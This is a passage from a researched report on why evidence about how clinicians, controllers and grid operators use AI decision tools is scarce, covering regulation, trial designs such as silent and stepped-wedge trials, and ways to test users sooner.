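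Remedies also transfer poorly between settings. Prompts to verify did not help Skitka's students, whereas the added steps in the food quiz by Buçinca and colleagues helped people catch the AI's errors. Both designs told users to think, but only the quiz changed what they had to do. A forced delay that helps someone choose a healthier meal could be dangerous for a pilot who has seconds to avoid a collision.

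Findings about explanations have also differed. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect and suggested that researchers focus elsewhere. Two years later the same team found larger gains over people alone when generative AI gave an explanation. Generative AI may give better explanations, or the experiments that included them may have differed in other ways, since explanations were not randomly assigned across the whole set. A developer who had removed explanations because of the first analysis would now have to reconsider.

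The 2026 analysis also found that results tended to be better when the person and the AI divided the task, much as they did in the Swedish MASAI trial. This is a promising idea to test in other settings, but Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons they made and treat such patterns as hypotheses for new experiments.

In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch recommends making users feel accountable for their decisions, along with showing the probability of each output and teaching users how the system reasons. But in the experiment with pilots, imposing accountability did not significantly change performance, even though pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. If so, making radiologists sign a statement of responsibility may not help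 them find more tumours.

Aviation's methods probably transfer better than its numerical results. Drawing on his move from professional flying to healthcare, Durney argues in *Patients Aren't Planes* (2026) that hospitals should adapt aviation's human factors practices and not just copy them. He writes that pilots trust their standard procedures because these have developed over a long time and are reviewed after every incident. A hospital can copy a cockpit checklist quickly, but it has to find out for itself which items its nurses skip on night shifts.

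## Why the missing studies are not done

TenneT's researchers could have tested how operators respond to poor advice from GridOptions, and hospitals could have checked Epic's sepsis model before switching on its alerts. Researchers have proposed several reasons why such studies don't happen, but most rest on expert judgement. Abulibdeh and colleagues give the fullest account for healthcare, but left ranking their reasons to future research. If a cause matters, more studies should be missing in industries where it is stronger, so comparing the three industries provides a rough test.

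### Approval and payment

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that a company gains little by studying whether its product helps patients. AI healthcare start-ups raise money in short cycles, and investors value them largely by milestones such as FDA clearance. The FDA recommends prospective trials but seldom requires them, and a comparison with an older product is usually enough for clearance. Payers cover cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that patients benefit. A company that spends two extra years on a trial may therefore run out of money while a competitor sells a similar product.

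This account of how companies behave is plausible, but it is an interpretation. The team counted trials and did not compare companies' finances or ask investors what they look for. The account would explain the small number of trials, but so would most of the other proposed causes.

The comparison with medicines is better evidence that approval rules matter. Drug companies also have impatient investors, yet they run large trials because the FDA requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness before it approves a new drug. But drug companies can expect years of patent protection and high prices if a trial succeeds. Without those rewards, many software companies might go out of business under the same rule instead of running more trials.

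The prediction holds fairly well across the three industries. Manufacturers must show that crews can manage cockpit equipment, and a company that wants to build a reactor must run simulator tests with operating crews. The FAA's planning tool SMART and the nuclear search assistant NIVA are not subject to those reviews, and there is little public evidence on how people use either.

The prediction is less accurate within healthcare. The FDA authorises devices in every specialty, mostly through the same 510(k) pathway, but the share of devices that Abulibdeh's team could link to a registered trial varied widely between specialties.

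| Specialty | Share with a registered trial | Number of devices |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 0.3% | 3 of 1,059 |
| Cardiovascular | 9.5% | 12 of 126 |
| Neurology | 9.7% | 6 of 62 |
| Anaesthesiology | 0% | 0 of 22 |
| Other | 14.8% | 13 of 88 |

The share for heart devices is more than 30 times the share for radiology, so the approval pathway cannot be the whole explanation. Heart devices may more often deal with events that happen soon enough for a trial to record them, while many radiology products only sharpen an image or reorder a list. The search also missed some radiology studies. Sivakumar and colleagues found prospective testing for 5% of radiology devices. Using that figure would remove much of the gap, although a broader search might also raise the figures for the other specialties.

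Insurance payments can't explain the missing studies in energy, because grid operators don't need insurers to cover their tools. The closest equivalent is probably a manager's need to justify the purchase. A manager who bought a forecasting tool to save money has to report how much it saved, but not how often staff wrongly overruled it.

Companies may also hold back because they don't know what a regulator would accept. In *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (Borfitz, 2026), Rodrigo Gameiro, a doctor studying biomedical informatics at Harvard, calls the FDA's documents too vague for companies to proceed with confidence. This is one expert's opinion, and it is not independent of the other account, because Gameiro works with MIT Critical Data, a research consortium founded by Leo Anthony Celi, who co-wrote the paper on the 1,357 devices.

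### Access to experts, sites and software

To study air traffic controllers using AI, a researcher needs an employer willing to take them off shift, a realistic simulator and a working copy of the software. Outsiders often have none of these. Even insiders have few people to study, since active pilots are hard to recruit and GridOptions had only eight users.

Studies of language models in medicine suggest how researchers work when access is difficult. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* reviewed 30 studies, of which 24 used a model through its public website and 14 used small test sets. Most of the studies used old, anonymised patient records, which the review attributes to concerns about ethics and privacy. The reviewers judged 20 of the 30 to be at high risk of bias.

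Researchers can easily obtain a public chatbot and a file of old cases. A sepsis alarm built into a hospital's record system is not open to the public, so studying it requires the hospital's cooperation and perhaps the vendor's. The review counted the studies researchers chose to do. It is reasonable to infer that they chose them because they could not do better ones, but the review did not test this.

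Limited access to users does not explain some of the clearest gaps in the research. Energy does have the least published evidence and healthcare the most, as would be expected if access were the main obstacle, because grid control rooms employ so few people. But the GridOptions evaluation had access to the control room and every user, and still included no cases with poor advice. Access should not be a barrier for the FAA either, since it employs the controllers and owns a human factors laboratory. Radiologists are far more numerous than grid operators, and Yu's team recruited 140 of them, yet public documents report human-in-the-loop testing for only 8% of radiology devices.

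Lack of access helps explain why independent studies are scarce, but it is a weaker explanation for why insiders, who have access, leave out important questions. Insiders may have run out of time, or they may have wanted to establish that people could operate the tool before testing anything else. They may also have preferred not to know, because a company that finds its staff following bad advice from the tool has to act and perhaps disclose the problem. No study has measured how often companies avoid questions for this reason.

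Hospitals, by contrast, have the clinicians and the records but often lack people to analyse the records. Celi told Borfitz that health systems cannot hire the ten data scientists and engineers they probably need. In the 2023 hospital survey, many hospitals reported that they did not check their models' accuracy locally. This is consistent with a shortage of analysts, but those hospitals could also have analysts and give them other work.

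### Products that change before results appear

Abulibdeh and colleagues warn that software can be obsolete by the time its trial ends. Publication alone can take long enough for software to become obsolete, as four examples from earlier sections show.

| Work | Data or research ended | Results appeared | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of 1,357 FDA-authorised devices | December 2025 | August 2026 | 8 months |
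| FAA research report on assuring AI in aircraft | September 2024 | June 2026 | 21 months |
| Polish colonoscopy study | Early 2022 | 2025 | About 3 years |
| Second Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model | 2020 | 2024 | About 4 years |

The audit's results took eight months to appear, even though the team worked entirely from public records, needed no ethics approval and recruited nobody. That makes eight months a useful minimum estimate of how long such research takes. In the Michigan case, Epic had revised the model two years before the results came out.

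A study with clinicians also takes time before the analysis begins. As an illustration, approval and contracts might take three months, recruitment three, observation six, and analysis and publication eight, a total of 20 months. A large trial would take longer.

Language models can change several times during a single study. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, points out that "GPT-4" referred to a series of models. OpenAI released the first in March 2023 and followed it with versions dated June and November. If a new version appears every four months, five will appear during a 20-month study. The differences between versions can be large. Zhang cites a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June versions.

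An update to an AI product changes how often users receive wrong advice and may change how willing they are to accept it, and both affect how many errors users and the AI make together. The results of a study finished before the update could therefore be wrong for the product people now use.

Some findings stay useful for longer, however. In *Authors' Reply*, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) argued in response to Zhang that treatments in health research are rarely identical across studies. Researchers can still learn something by combining results from two hospitals that teach the same exercise programme differently, for example. Findings about an AI tool's accuracy apply to the version tested, but users' habits can last much longer. Students using a joystick missed events that their aid did not announce, and radiologists made a similar mistake with far newer software.

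Rapid change should hinder research on language models the most and research on stable products the least. The extensive testing of ACAS X, whose advice is fixed, and the shortage of evidence on NIVA fit this pattern. Epic's sepsis model does not, because hundreds of hospitals used the original version and the company revised it only after outsiders had published their evaluation.

Studies also lose some of their value for reasons unrelated to speed, such as omitting details that are easy to record. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* found that only 54 of 137 studies gave the date when researchers questioned the chatbot. Without a date or a version number, a reader cannot tell which model the results describe.

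A hospital that controls its software can keep one version in place while researchers study it, which is harder with a product that the vendor updates remotely. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* suggests that institutions consider freezing the version they use and test again before each upgrade. Newer models generally scored higher in that study, but models from the same period differed so much that a recent release date did not guarantee quality.

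Delay matters most just after launch. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6% had been recalled, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. A 20-month study begun on the day of clearance would finish too late to warn of the problems behind those early recalls, though many recalls involve faults that a study of users would not have found.

### Separate disciplines

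Computer scientists build the models, human factors researchers study the people who use them, and doctors or engineers run the workplaces where the models are used. Each group has its own journals and vocabulary, so one group may not know about a study that another has done.

Of the 24 studies in the survey by Bach and colleagues, 13 described the contact between people and AI as "interaction", "collaboration" or both. Four each used a different term: "assisting", "hand-offs", "handover" and "partnership". The other seven had no term for it. The wider literature also uses "teaming", "cooperation", "symbiosis", "coordination" and "complementarity", which may or may not mean the same thing.

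The reviewers ran into the problem themselves when they tried to register their plan with PROSPERO, a register of systematic reviews. Their survey was not eligible, partly because it included no outcome directly relevant to human health, although 17 of the 24 studies they later found were about healthcare.

Fields also differ in their standards of proof. A simulator experiment with 16 controllers is respectable in human factors, where each session can produce hours of detailed observation. A medical reviewer used to trials like MASAI, with 106,000 women, may consider an experiment that size too small to publish. A computer scientist may see little reason to test 16 people on one system when a benchmark can compare ten systems in a day.

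The separation between disciplines doesn't clearly stop people from doing research. Healthcare should be the most affected, because many professions share the work, but it has the most published studies of the three fields. Aviation should be the least affected, because engineers and psychologists have worked together there for decades. Separate disciplines do seem to make research harder to find and combine, which would contribute to the low counts in reviews.

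Bach and colleagues report that developers usually work in isolation from users, and even from the designers responsible for the user's experience. This may make studies of use less likely while a product is still in development. Their evidence comes from earlier work rather than the 24 studies they reviewed, which were all selected because they involved users. Developers who do want to measure how people use a tool have no agreed short list of what to measure. Karraz and Shahin mention a catalogue of more than 90 characteristics of human-AI interaction in healthcare.

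### Cheap benchmarks and academic careers

Many researchers believe that universities and funders reward building models more than studying users. Model builders can often use existing data. For example, MIMIC, a set of anonymised records from a Boston hospital, has been available to researchers since 2001, and Celi's consortium grew out of it. According to Borfitz, such shared datasets have led to thousands of scientific publications.

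Open patient records have been very good for medical research. A doctoral student can use them to train a model and report its accuracy without working with any clinicians. But the records generally cannot show how a doctor would have responded to the model's advice, because the doctor never saw it. To find that out, the student would have to persuade doctors to spend several hours taking part in a study.

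Publication counts support the first half of the argument, that researchers test models alone more often than they test them with users. Salmela and colleagues found this pattern in security research, and Asan and Choudhury found a similar focus on algorithms even in human factors publications.

These counts do not establish that funding or careers are the reason, because they leave out the proposals that funders turned down and the studies that researchers never proposed. The evidence for that part of the argument is mostly expert opinion and the obvious difference in cost.

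Most of the teaming experiments that Kargarnovin and colleagues found are recent, so plenty of researchers now find work with people worthwhile. Career disincentives therefore do not fully explain why such studies are missing in aviation, healthcare and energy. Many of the experiments took place in games or belonged to no particular industry. Researchers seem to favour convenient studies, and online volunteers are much easier to recruit than reactor operators.

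Funders have also paid for research on users when it suited their purposes. NASA supported the early experiments on automation bias, and the European Union funds AI4REALNET, which plans to measure how power grid, railway and air traffic operators work with AI. In both cases, public money supported research on industries with strong public oversight. Start-ups selling hospital software may have no comparable source of funding.

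### Whose job it is

A developer can argue that how people use its software depends on the hospital. The hospital can assume that the regulator has looked into it, and the regulator can point to legal limits on what it may demand. As a result, the study may not be done even if all three think it is worthwhile.

Celi described something like this to Borfitz. At a meeting called by the US Department of Health and Human Services, government officials said they were decades behind the researchers, and the researchers said they were decades behind in the science of evaluation. This is one participant's anecdote, but it suggests that each group may be waiting for expertise the other doesn't have.

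The European Union's AI Act is firmer evidence because it divides responsibility in writing. Its strictest duties for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as safety components in critical infrastructure and in products like those used for robot-assisted surgery.

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider, usually the developer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The system must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

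According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) has a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither duty requires a test of whether the people in charge catch wrong output. A provider might run one anyway to meet the Act's other requirements, which include monitoring a product after sale. But a provider could also describe automation bias in the manual, a hospital could send its staff on a course, and both could believe they had met their obligations.

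Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this division does not match the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the design, which causes some of the bias, but other causes lie in the user's motivation and the organisation of the work. Only the provider has a duty to enable awareness of the bias, and although it can display a warning on the screen, it can't change how many nurses work a night shift.

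Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that anyone could enforce the duty easily. To prove that a person relied too much on the AI, an investigator has to know what the right decision would have been, and often nobody does. They want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias, and call for more of that research. Their paper is a legal analysis and has no data on how companies behave.

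Awareness might not be enough, since in Skitka's experiments telling students to verify did not help and explaining the errors helped only partly.

Most of these duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them from their original dates.

| AI system | How the oversight duties apply | From |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in electricity supply | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
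| Medical device that needs an outside assessment | Directly, alongside medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component covered by EU aviation law | Through aviation rules, which must take the Act's requirements into account | When the EU adopts those rules |
| High-risk system already on the market before its date | Only if its design changes significantly | After the change |
| Existing high-risk system intended for public authorities | Directly | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

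The dates for medical devices could change again. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify medical device law and amend the list that links the AI Act to product laws.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the postponement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, so companies still have no official standard for designing human oversight.

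The exemption for existing products may matter more than the delay. It covers a type and model if the first unit entered the market before the deadline, so a hospital could buy an exempt product years later. The exemption could also discourage companies from improving their products. If a company learned that its display misled users, a thorough redesign might count as a significant change and make the product subject to the full set of duties. Whether companies will respond this way is unknown, because the rules are not yet in force.

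The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude software used only for purposes such as user assistance or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A tool that recommends switching actions on a power grid could be classified either way. Its developer might describe it as a way to save money, while an engineer might point out that a bad recommendation could overload a line. If the developer's description were accepted, the Act would not require the developer to design the tool for oversight.

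Divided responsibility cannot explain every gap. If it were the main cause, an organisation that both runs a tool and oversees its safety should have the best evidence. TenneT partly fits this pattern, since it helped evaluate its own tool and published the results. But the FAA, which both runs American air traffic control and oversees its safety, has published very little about how people use SMART. When one organisation has both roles, it is clearly responsible for the study, but there may be no outside body with the power to require it.

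### How much of the lag nobody could avoid

A simpler explanation is that people have to be using a system before anyone can study how they use it. Researchers cannot observe how nurses use an alarm in ordinary work until a hospital installs it, and a habit that takes two years to form will take at least two years to measure. On this view, the evidence will eventually arrive, and the shortage gives little reason to fault the people responsible.

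The explanation is right about some kinds of evidence and wrong about others.

| What researchers want to know | Earliest they could find out | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Whether users reject wrong advice | Before deployment, with a simulator or old cases | The 2025 test of GridOptions included no poor advice |
| Whether a model is accurate on local records | Before deployment | Nearly four in ten US hospitals with predictive models reported no check in 2023 |
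| How often staff accept advice at work | In the first weeks of use | The public evidence on SMART is one airline's count |
| Whether users lose skill | After months or years of use | Colonoscopy studies in 2025 and 2026 disagree |
| Whether serious harm becomes rarer | After years, if there are enough cases | The MASAI trial reported interval cancers in 2026, but not deaths |

Researchers could have obtained the evidence in the first two rows before anyone relied on the tool. Most of the studies surveyed by Bach and colleagues tested systems at an early stage, so early work with users is possible. Most of the unavoidable delay comes from obtaining the evidence in the last two rows.

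If studies were missing only because there hasn't been enough time to do them, evidence should accumulate as products age. Europe shows some sign of this, as the share of certified radiology products with any peer-reviewed evidence rose between 2020 and 2023. But the later review covered many more products than the earlier one, so the rise does not show that any given product gained evidence as it got older.

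Hospitals already had the records they needed to test the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model, so the time it takes to gather evidence is a weaker explanation for the lack of studies in this case.

Some avoidable delays also make a study permanently impossible. The Norwegian researchers measured how many growths doctors found before the AI arrived, so they could compare later results with that baseline. A hospital that starts using the software before measuring this can still test its doctors two years later, but if it has no good record of how they performed without the AI, it can never find out how much they have changed.

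## How much evidence should come before use, and how to get it sooner

If a hospital waits for complete evidence before using an AI tool, patients may miss out on help that would have worked. If it instead introduces the tool in every ward at once, it may never find out whether the tool works, because no ward is left for comparison. People disagree about which mistake is worse, but several methods can produce useful evidence before a tool is widely used.

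### Three positions

Abulibdeh and colleagues want evidence before use, so they propose that the FDA require companies to register a prospective trial before it clears any moderate- or high-risk AI device. Their best argument is that patients otherwise bear the burden of the uncertainty, which society doesn't accept for new drugs. They say they want to make innovation count, not slow it down.

Others would deploy AI first and learn from its use. Harrison.ai took a limited version of this position when it asked the FDA to exempt some radiology software from review before sale and offered to monitor it afterwards. The best argument for this view is that existing care also harms people. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 patient records from Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in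 and around Nairobi. They found a safety concern in 37% of the notes that clinicians had written before seeing any advice from the AI.

Penda came close to putting into practice the idea of deploying a tool and learning from its use. In 2024 it gave clinicians a button that sent a patient's notes to a language model, and they used it in 36,670 consultations over three months. According to the same review, 115 of the 1,469 responses (7.8%) contained harmful advice, and clinicians followed it at least partly in 67 of those cases. In 118 cases, the AI's advice reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the harmful advice.

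Penda then redesigned the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) explains that the advice had to reach clinicians at key decisions without giving them too many alerts. By April 2025 the new version was in a randomised trial, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, treatment failure was estimated to be less likely with the AI, but the result was also consistent with no effect. Clinicians with the AI wrote better notes and treatment plans.

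Penda learned this much within about a year of the period the doctors reviewed, which is quick for medical research. But it learned whether patients did better only because it ran a trial with a comparison group. Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's sepsis model for years without producing comparable evidence.

A third position is to match the evidence required to the risk and widen use in stages. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's health, recommends first running the AI without showing clinicians its output, then a small pilot with clinicians, then a study of patient outcomes with a comparison group. EASA's aviation guidance similarly sets stricter requirements for AI with more authority. The best argument for this view is that no single standard can suit both a tool that searches documents and one that alerts a nurse that a patient may be about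 to die.

### A tool that reads documents and a tool that raises an alarm

In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a tool that reads medical notes and records the side effects of cancer immunotherapy, which research staff usually do by hand. On 263 old notes, the tool had an F1 score of 0.92 for detecting current side effects. F1 combines the share of real cases the tool finds with the share of its findings that are right, and a perfect score is 1. In three months of unseen use on 884 new notes, the tool scored between 0.72 and 0.79 on a somewhat broader set of judgements.

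Seventeen staff then reviewed 20 notes, some with the tool and some without. With the tool, the median time per note fell from about seven minutes to four. Agreement between staff rose from at most 0.51 to at least 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their grading of the side effects did not clearly become more accurate. Staff may have agreed more because they accepted the same suggestions from the tool, including the wrong ones.

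Requiring this much evidence before use seems reasonable even for a document tool, since gathering it took a few months and fewer than 20 users. Requiring proof that patients live longer would be excessive, because a mistake in a record usually harms nobody directly and other people can correct it. Deploying the tool first and learning from its use is also defensible, provided someone regularly checks a sample of its output against the original notes. Without these checks, staff could increasingly agree with each other while the errors stayed in the records.

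The choice is harder for a tool that warns when a ward patient may soon have a cardiac arrest. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) compared 164,761 admissions to three Korean hospitals before and after the hospitals introduced such a tool, DeepCARS. Ward cardiac arrests were 21% less frequent afterwards, down from about 1.4 per 1,000 admissions. If the tool caused the whole reduction, a hospital with the same initial rate and 18,000 admissions a year would have about 11 avoidable arrests while it waited two years for a trial.

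But the benefit is uncertain. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 randomised trials of ward surveillance and estimated that the odds of death with predictive alerts were 1.22 times those with standard care, with a plausible range from 0.61 to 2.31. The alerts might prevent many deaths or cause some, and the reviewers had very low confidence in the estimate.

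A trial of an urgent alert is itself a use of it, so evidence on outcomes can sensibly be required only before wide use, not before any use. Deploying the alert everywhere and learning later is worse, because an alert can change how staff behave towards every patient on a ward, including those it never flags. Staged use fits best, but someone still has to decide which tools count as low-risk, and even a nuclear plant's document search can affect an emergency procedure, as described above.

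### Running the AI unseen

In a silent trial, the AI processes real cases as they arrive, but the staff treating the patients don't see its output. Researchers later compare the output with what happened. The trial shows whether the data arrive in time, how many alerts the tool would raise and whether it is as accurate as it was on old records. Nobody has to change how they work, and the hospital can use the same months to measure how well staff do without the AI.

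Melissa McCradden, who leads a project writing international guidance on silent trials, told mivision that she would like these trials to become a mandatory part of adopting AI in medicine. One reason is that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another, as Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* points out.

Results from silent use vary. At London's Great Ormond Street Hospital, a model that predicts how long children with heart disease will stay did about as well in six months of silent use as in earlier tests, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. At another hospital, a model that predicts missed MRI appointments got worse at ranking patients by risk. Over 13 months of silent use, its score fell from 0.65 to 0.61, where 0.5 is no better than chance.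 *From prediction to practice* attributes the drop partly to changes in the kinds of appointment and in how staff recorded the reasons for them.

Silent trials don't test how people use a tool. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, 2026) found 75 of them. Nearly all reported technical measures, but relatively few discussed how people would interact with the tool. There were no formal guidelines for running these trials. A hospital that goes straight from a silent trial to full use has tested only how the tool performs on its own.

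### Planted errors and early live use

Hospitals could also test users in simulators with planted errors, as suggested above for air traffic and grid control, before any patient is at risk. Karraz and Shahin cite an experiment in which machine-learning recommendations influenced clinicians' choice of treatment even when the recommendations were poor, and more so when the clinicians were under greater mental load. Simulator tests should therefore include the workload of a busy shift.

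Researchers can test how people use an AI before the AI exists. In the study of heart-lung machine operators by Seelam and colleagues, experts wrote the AI's advice by hand, so they could have included bad advice with little extra work. The test should also cover omission errors, by including patients who get worse while the AI raises no alert. A simulator cannot reproduce habits formed over months or the consequences of a real mistake.

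The next step is a small live evaluation, in which a few clinicians use the tool on real patients while researchers watch closely. The reporting guideline for these studies is DECIDE-AI (Developmental and Exploratory Clinical Investigations of Decision Support Systems Driven by AI). According to *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, it has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. Researchers should describe who is meant to use the system, where it fits into care, which safety problems they looked for and which human factors they evaluated.

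DECIDE-AI makes it harder to publish a study of an AI tool without mentioning its users. But it is a reporting guideline, so a badly designed study could still follow every item. Early live studies are too small to measure rare harm, and are best at finding practical faults, such as an alert that goes to a doctor who has left the ward. They are still less common than they could be. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* reviewed 20 studies, and only eight took place in live or prospective settings.

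### Using the roll-out as an experiment

Most large organisations introduce a tool at some sites before others. If they choose the order at random and collect the same data everywhere, the sites still waiting can serve as a comparison. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, suits managers who intend to give everyone the tool eventually. Comparing sites in the same month helps separate the tool's effect from changes that happen everywhere, such as a bad flu season.

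*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes VITAL-MD, a trial that introduced DeepCARS at four Korean hospitals in random order between April 2025 and March 2026. The researchers planned for about 72,700 admissions, including 7,002 patients who would trigger an alert, and expect results in 2027.

The trial may record fewer cardiac arrests than it needs. The plan assumes that 6.7% of patients who trigger an alert would have an arrest without the AI. An earlier study of the same software, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, found a rate of about 2%, even among patients whose alerts staff had not acted on. If the true rate is that low, the trial would need more than three times as many patients to detect the same relative reduction.

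A staggered roll-out without randomisation is easier to run but harder to interpret. Kim, Yoo and colleagues found their 21% reduction in such a study. The three hospitals adopted DeepCARS at different times, but the periods with and without it overlapped only briefly, so the main analysis did not adjust for calendar year. When the researchers matched patients from the same hospital and year, deaths were still clearly lower with the AI, but the reduction in arrests was no longer statistically significant. Both studies had several authors who worked for VUNO, which makes the software.

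Hospitals can check a tool's effect by comparing wards that use it with wards that never receive it. At Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland, an AI program sorts patients into confirmed, possible and ruled-out sepsis, and staff see the quality of their sepsis care on dashboards. *An artificial intelligence-powered learning health system to improve sepsis detection* reports that deaths among patients the program flagged fell on wards with the system but not on the control wards. The system also included a standard plan for treating sepsis, so the AI may not be the only cause of the drop.

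Researchers can also randomise smaller units, but then the groups may influence each other. *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* randomised rooms on one 85-bed floor to have an AI risk display or not. The display did not improve outcomes. Staff who learned from the display which signs to watch for could have used that knowledge in the other rooms, which would hide some of the benefit. The Kenyan trial randomised clinicians instead of patients to avoid this problem.

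The FAA had a similar opportunity with SMART. In the seven weeks before the tool went nationwide, the FAA could have compared the workload of controllers who had it with that of controllers in most of the country, who did not, but the published results cover only the rerouted flights. Seven weeks is short, but a slower roll-out in random order would have done little harm if the tool was not urgently needed. A grid operator with a single control room has no second site to compare, but it could alternate weeks with and without an AI tool.

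### What a log of overrides can show

The cheapest method is to log the advice and how people respond to it, as suggested above for SMART. Logging costs little once the software is in place, and it can cover every user. The log can show that one ward rejects nearly all alerts, or that acceptance has gradually risen to 100%, which may mean that nobody is checking the advice any more.

But researchers can draw the wrong conclusions from a log if they treat it as an experiment. In the earlier DeepCARS study, staff acted on 1,409 of 2,906 alerts within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests followed 1.06% of the alerts they acted on and 2.07% of the rest. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but staff had in effect chosen which alerts went into each group. They may not have acted on some alerts because nothing more could be done for the patient. If a patient had an arrest an hour after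 an alert, before anyone could respond, that alert might also count as ignored. Either would make responding to alerts look more effective than it was.

The same caution applies to TREWS, an American sepsis alert. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours.

Logs are more informative when experts review both the AI's advice and what users did with it. In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues had a panel examine 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious kind of alert. The panel considered the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918 cases. Across all 1,000 cases, clinicians followed the advice fully in 195, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' decisions were unjustified in 716 cases. The advice was neutral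 or unsafe in only 82 cases, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions involved good advice that clinicians mishandled. The larger problem was disuse, which the acceptance rate alone would not have revealed.

A hospital also has to review some patients without alerts, whom such a log leaves out.

### Two scales for deciding what comes next

The human readiness scale sets the order in which to test a technology with users. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2022) describes an Army technology that was not ready for use, partly because nobody had required that a person be able to carry it. The scale became an American national standard in September 2021. Steelman and Handley list its levels in *A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)*. The hospital alert examples in the table are illustrative.

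| Level | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles of human performance observed | Study how nurses notice that a patient is getting worse |
| 2 | Human-centred concepts and guidelines defined | Decide who should receive an alert |
| 3 | Requirements set for how people and technology interact | Specify how quickly a nurse must be able to check an alert |
| 4 | Modelling and tests of parts of the task | Compare two alert designs on a mock-up |
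| 5 | Prototype evaluated in simulations of parts of the task | Staff respond to simulated alerts, some of them wrong |
| 6 | Mature design demonstrated in a realistic simulation or real setting | Staff work a full shift on a simulated ward |
| 7 | Complete design tested in the real setting with representative users | A few wards use the tool under observation |
| 8 | Complete design tested and approved in actual operations | Hospitals adopt it one by one |
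| 9 | Successful use in all expected conditions, with systematic monitoring | Routine use with logs and regular reviews |

Silent trials are not in the table because they have no users. A silent trial can raise a tool's technology readiness level without raising its human readiness. *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) proposes that an AI system pass both a technical test and a human readiness test at each level, so that the two rise together. In the paper's example, a tool that ranks repairs passes level 4 only when the model reaches its target accuracy and maintenance staff have tried parts of the task on a prototype. The paper illustrates the method but does not report whether it leads to safer tools.

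Abulibdeh and colleagues propose a simpler set of testing phases for medical devices that use AI. In Phase 0, before clearance, the company tests the AI on varied past data and reports which patient groups the data cover. In Phase 1, around the time of clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients in real clinical work measures safety and ease of use. In Phase 2, after clearance, a trial of at least 2,000 patients at several centres measures outcomes that matter to patients.

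Despite the strong language in their paper, the ladder is closer to staged use than to full proof before use. It is easy to understand, and most of the registered trials they found would fall short of even its 500-patient minimum. But a fixed number of patients suits some tools much better than others. VITAL-MD planned for 7,002 patients at high risk, and detecting modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions at Penda's clinics would have taken more than 100,000. Testing the tool that reads notes about side effects would not require 2,000 patients. The ladder also doesn't specifically require a test with planted errors, which is the quickest way to learn whether users catch the AI's mistakes.

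### A hospital alert, step by step

VITAL-MD has no preset criteria for stopping. Kim and colleagues reason that the software, DeepCARS, runs passively and poses minimal risk. This seems too confident, because DeepCARS replaces the hospitals' older warning scores, and nurses who see no alert may check a patient less often. A hospital should decide what result would make it stop using the tool before it has spent money on it and drawn on people's goodwill.

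A group of four hospitals, each with about 850 beds and 18,000 ward admissions a year, could introduce a similar alert as follows. The sizes and limits are illustrative.

| Step | Size and duration | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Test on past records | One year of admissions at one hospital; 2 months | The AI finds no more deteriorating patients than the current score does with the same number of alerts, or finds them only after staff have already acted |
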